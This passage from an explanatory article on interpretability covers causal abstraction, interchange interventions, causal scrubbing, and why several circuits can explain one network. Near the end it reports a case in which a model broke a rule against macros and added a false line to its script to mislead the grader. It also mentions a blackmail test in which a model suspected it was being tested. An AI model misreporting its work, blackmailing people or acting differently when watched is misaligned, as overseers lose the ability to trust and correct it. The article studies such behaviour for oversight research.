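The third option is a causal model, a small set of named variables with rules for how they affect each other. "This neuron represents the year" might become "the year in the prompt sets the neuron's value, which sets the year in the answer". Unlike a set of inputs, a causal model predicts what will happen if someone changes the neuron. But it leaves out anything the word "year" suggests beyond those rules. Replacing "year" with "Z" in the same rules would not change the result of any test.

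### Testing a sentence about a small circuit

Suppose a network reads three digits, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and someone explains it by saying, "It checks whether the first number is large and whether the second number is large, and outputs yes if either one is." To test this, someone must first define "large", for instance as greater than 3, and specify that "either" includes the case where both are large. The rule comes from an example in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), but the two networks below are invented.

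| | Threshold network | Maximum network |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | max(0, *x*₁ − 3) | *x*₁ |
| Second neuron | max(0, *x*₂ − 3) | max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) |
| Third neuron | *x*₃ | *x*₃ |
| Says yes if | first + second > 0 | first + second > 3 |

Both networks follow the rule on all 1,000 possible inputs. But the maximum network adds the outputs of its first two neurons to get the larger of the two numbers, then compares that with 3. It never checks the second number separately, so the sentence correctly explains only the threshold network.

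Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues developed as a foundation for such explanations, provides a way to detect the difference:

1. Write the sentence as a causal model. Here, *A* is true if *x*₁ > 3, *B* is true if *x*₂ > 3, and the answer is *A* OR *B*.
2. Assign parts of the network to the variables. The first neuron goes with *A* and the second with *B*, while the third has no counterpart.
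3. State which activations correspond to which values. In the threshold network, any activation above zero means "true".
4. Change a part of the network, make the corresponding change in the causal model, and compare the results.

The causal model is an exact abstraction if the results match for every permitted change. It can leave out many details, such as the third neuron and the difference between activations of 2 and 5, but the choice of what to merge matters. Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson made it peck is misleading, because scarlet would have had the same effect.

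An interchange intervention can run both networks on the input (2, 0, 7), for which both output no, and replace the second neuron's activation with its activation on (9, 9, 1). In the causal model, *A* stays false and *B* becomes true, so the output should be yes. The activations of the threshold network's first two neurons now sum to 0 + 6 = 6, and it outputs yes. In the maximum network they sum to 2 + 0 = 2, so it still outputs no, and the explanation fails for that network.

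A single failure is enough to reject an exact explanation, but an average can hide it. Over all pairs of inputs, swapping the second neuron of the maximum network gives the predicted answer 87% of the time. A network that always output yes would do nearly as well, because the predicted answer is yes in 84% of cases.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* reports that trained networks, too, can be perfectly accurate on a task and still fail such swaps. It also notes that there are astronomically many ways to match a large network's parts to the variables, so researchers use probes and similar tools to find likely candidates. If they can train the network themselves, they can also include the swaps in training so that it learns to fit the causal model.

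### Making every permitted replacement at once

Causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation together. It replaces every activation that, according to the explanation, could be different without affecting the behaviour, then measures how well the network still performs. For the two small networks, one run might go as follows:

1. Choose a random input, such as (2, 1, 7), for which the correct answer is no.
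2. Replace the first neuron's activation with its value on another input whose first number is also at most 3, such as (3, 9, 4).
3. Replace the second neuron's activation with its value on another input whose second number is also at most 3, such as (0, 3, 1).
4. Replace the third neuron's activation with its value on any input, since the explanation doesn't mention it.

In the threshold network, the first two neurons still add up to 0, and the answer stays no. In the maximum network, they add up to 3 + 3, so the answer changes to yes, contrary to the explanation. In deeper networks, the procedure works backwards from the output and makes such replacements at every step.

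Redwood Research takes replacement activations from other inputs because setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. When people call a component unimportant in an explanation, they usually mean that its information is irrelevant to the task, not that the network would work without it.

The test checks only whether the neuron and the variable sort inputs into the same groups, not which activation stands for which value. A neuron that was active for small first numbers would pass just as well as one that was active for large ones, provided the rest of the network worked with that reversed coding.

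Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In the researchers' explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. Another head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. They scored the explanation on a scale where 0% is the performance with randomly shuffled answers and 100% is the network's normal performance. The score was 88% when they also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they specified this for the other head instead, and 72% when they specified both.

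More detail lowered the score because it allowed more replacements, and so more chances for the explanation to be wrong. A vague explanation can do well under causal scrubbing because it claims very little. With Mu and Andreas's formulas for neurons, by contrast, extra length could only improve the best fit.

The method also showed that a popular explanation was incomplete. Small language models often continue repeated text through a process called induction. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mary", an attention head finds what followed the earlier "Mary" and predicts "Smith". A formal version of this account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. A revised version, which let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information, recovered 86% but is much harder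 to state in a sentence.

Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, it cannot show which one the network uses. It can also score a rule too highly if the explanation omits a component that normally counteracts the rule. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes. Redwood also regards even a successful explanation as open to revision, as ARC does with heuristic explanations.

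The results later led Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, to doubt that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples, or that interpretability research will. He wishes the group had never tried. Another commenter replied that the sines and cosines in the modular addition network had held up quite well under a test of this kind. That network is a toy example, so the two views are compatible.

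### Many explanations for one network

More than one formal explanation of a network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

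The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. Each could be read as a series of logical operations in about 536 consistent ways on average. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

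Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

XOR may exaggerate the problem because its two true/false inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks on more logical tasks at once, but only up to four tasks. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models could be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

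Knowing a network's behaviour isn't enough to know its circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had all learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried this information in at least 90% of swaps, roughly speaking, had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

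The circuit found also depends on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which offers stability guarantees, notes that replacing these examples with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. Formal explanations therefore share the sensitivity to wording that makes English descriptions unreliable.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, rather than expecting only one. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Researchers who want a unique explanation could tighten the rules, for example by requiring that an explanation account for every internal state and that any omissions be justified. They could also require it to pass several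 different kinds of test.

The first reply is reasonable if the surviving explanations agree on the cases that matter. If two circuits predict different effects from the same edit to the network, anyone who wants to make that edit has to find out which is right.

### Mappings that do the network's work

The examples so far matched variables to particular neurons, but researchers often allow a variable to correspond to a direction in the activations, or to something more complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if this mapping is unrestricted.

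The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then act as a look-up table that assigns each activation whatever value the algorithm requires. We would then wrongly attribute the mapping's calculation to the network. The maximum network happens to avoid this problem because (9, 9, 1) and (9, 0, 1) produce the same activations, so no look-up table for that layer could recover whether the second number is large.

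The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied language models with random weights, using a task that involves completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". With a flexible mapping, interchange interventions matched an algorithm for this task 100% of the time, even though the models had learned nothing. The researchers also found a match in small trained models that cannot solve the task.

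The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which rotate or stretch the activations but cannot act as a look-up table. The theorem doesn't apply to these. But researchers must then assume that the network stores information linearly, and if it doesn't, they may reject a correct explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. But researchers had found them in small recurrent networks, so the assumption is plausible for language models but not safe for every network.

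Another option is to consider how complex the mapping is. Sutter and colleagues found that as models trained, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that complexity gives some information about what a model has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

These results weaken the claim that formal statements settle whether a verbal explanation is correct. A failed swap can rule out a precise explanation, as it did for the maximum network, but a successful swap may be consistent with thousands of other explanations. A swap may also fail because the verbal explanation was translated badly into a formal one. If a network treats numbers above 4 as large, a test with a threshold of 3 could reject an explanation that was basically right.

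Words aren't the only source of proposals either. The rule that "twitter" suppresses a feature for web addresses came from the weights.

### Decisions that need no formal claim

Some verbal explanations are hard to formalise but still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The instructions ruled out macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its script saying it had not. According to NLA descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work.

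Nobody has defined "mislead" in terms of activations. But a reviewer who reads the description knows to compare the line with the script, and can confirm that the line is false without settling what the model intended. The descriptions of unexpected Russian answers were useful in the same way, because they led researchers to the faulty training data. When researchers use a description only to decide where to look, a mistake wastes some time, and the next check will probably catch it.

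A vague claim can also predict the direction of a change, such as a model showing fewer signs of recognising a test when the test is more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rate of these signs only for comparisons. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

Shlegeris recommends judging methods that examine models' internals by how much they help with a practical task, rather than by how faithful their explanations are. Anthropic ran this kind of test in its audits, where an NLA helped an automated investigator find a hidden motive more often.

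An untested description is a poor basis for changing a model, as Huang and colleagues found with GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. It is also a poor basis for declaring a model safe, and a lack of worrying descriptions is only weak evidence of safety. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model's suspicion that it might be in a test appeared more often in its responses than in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test.
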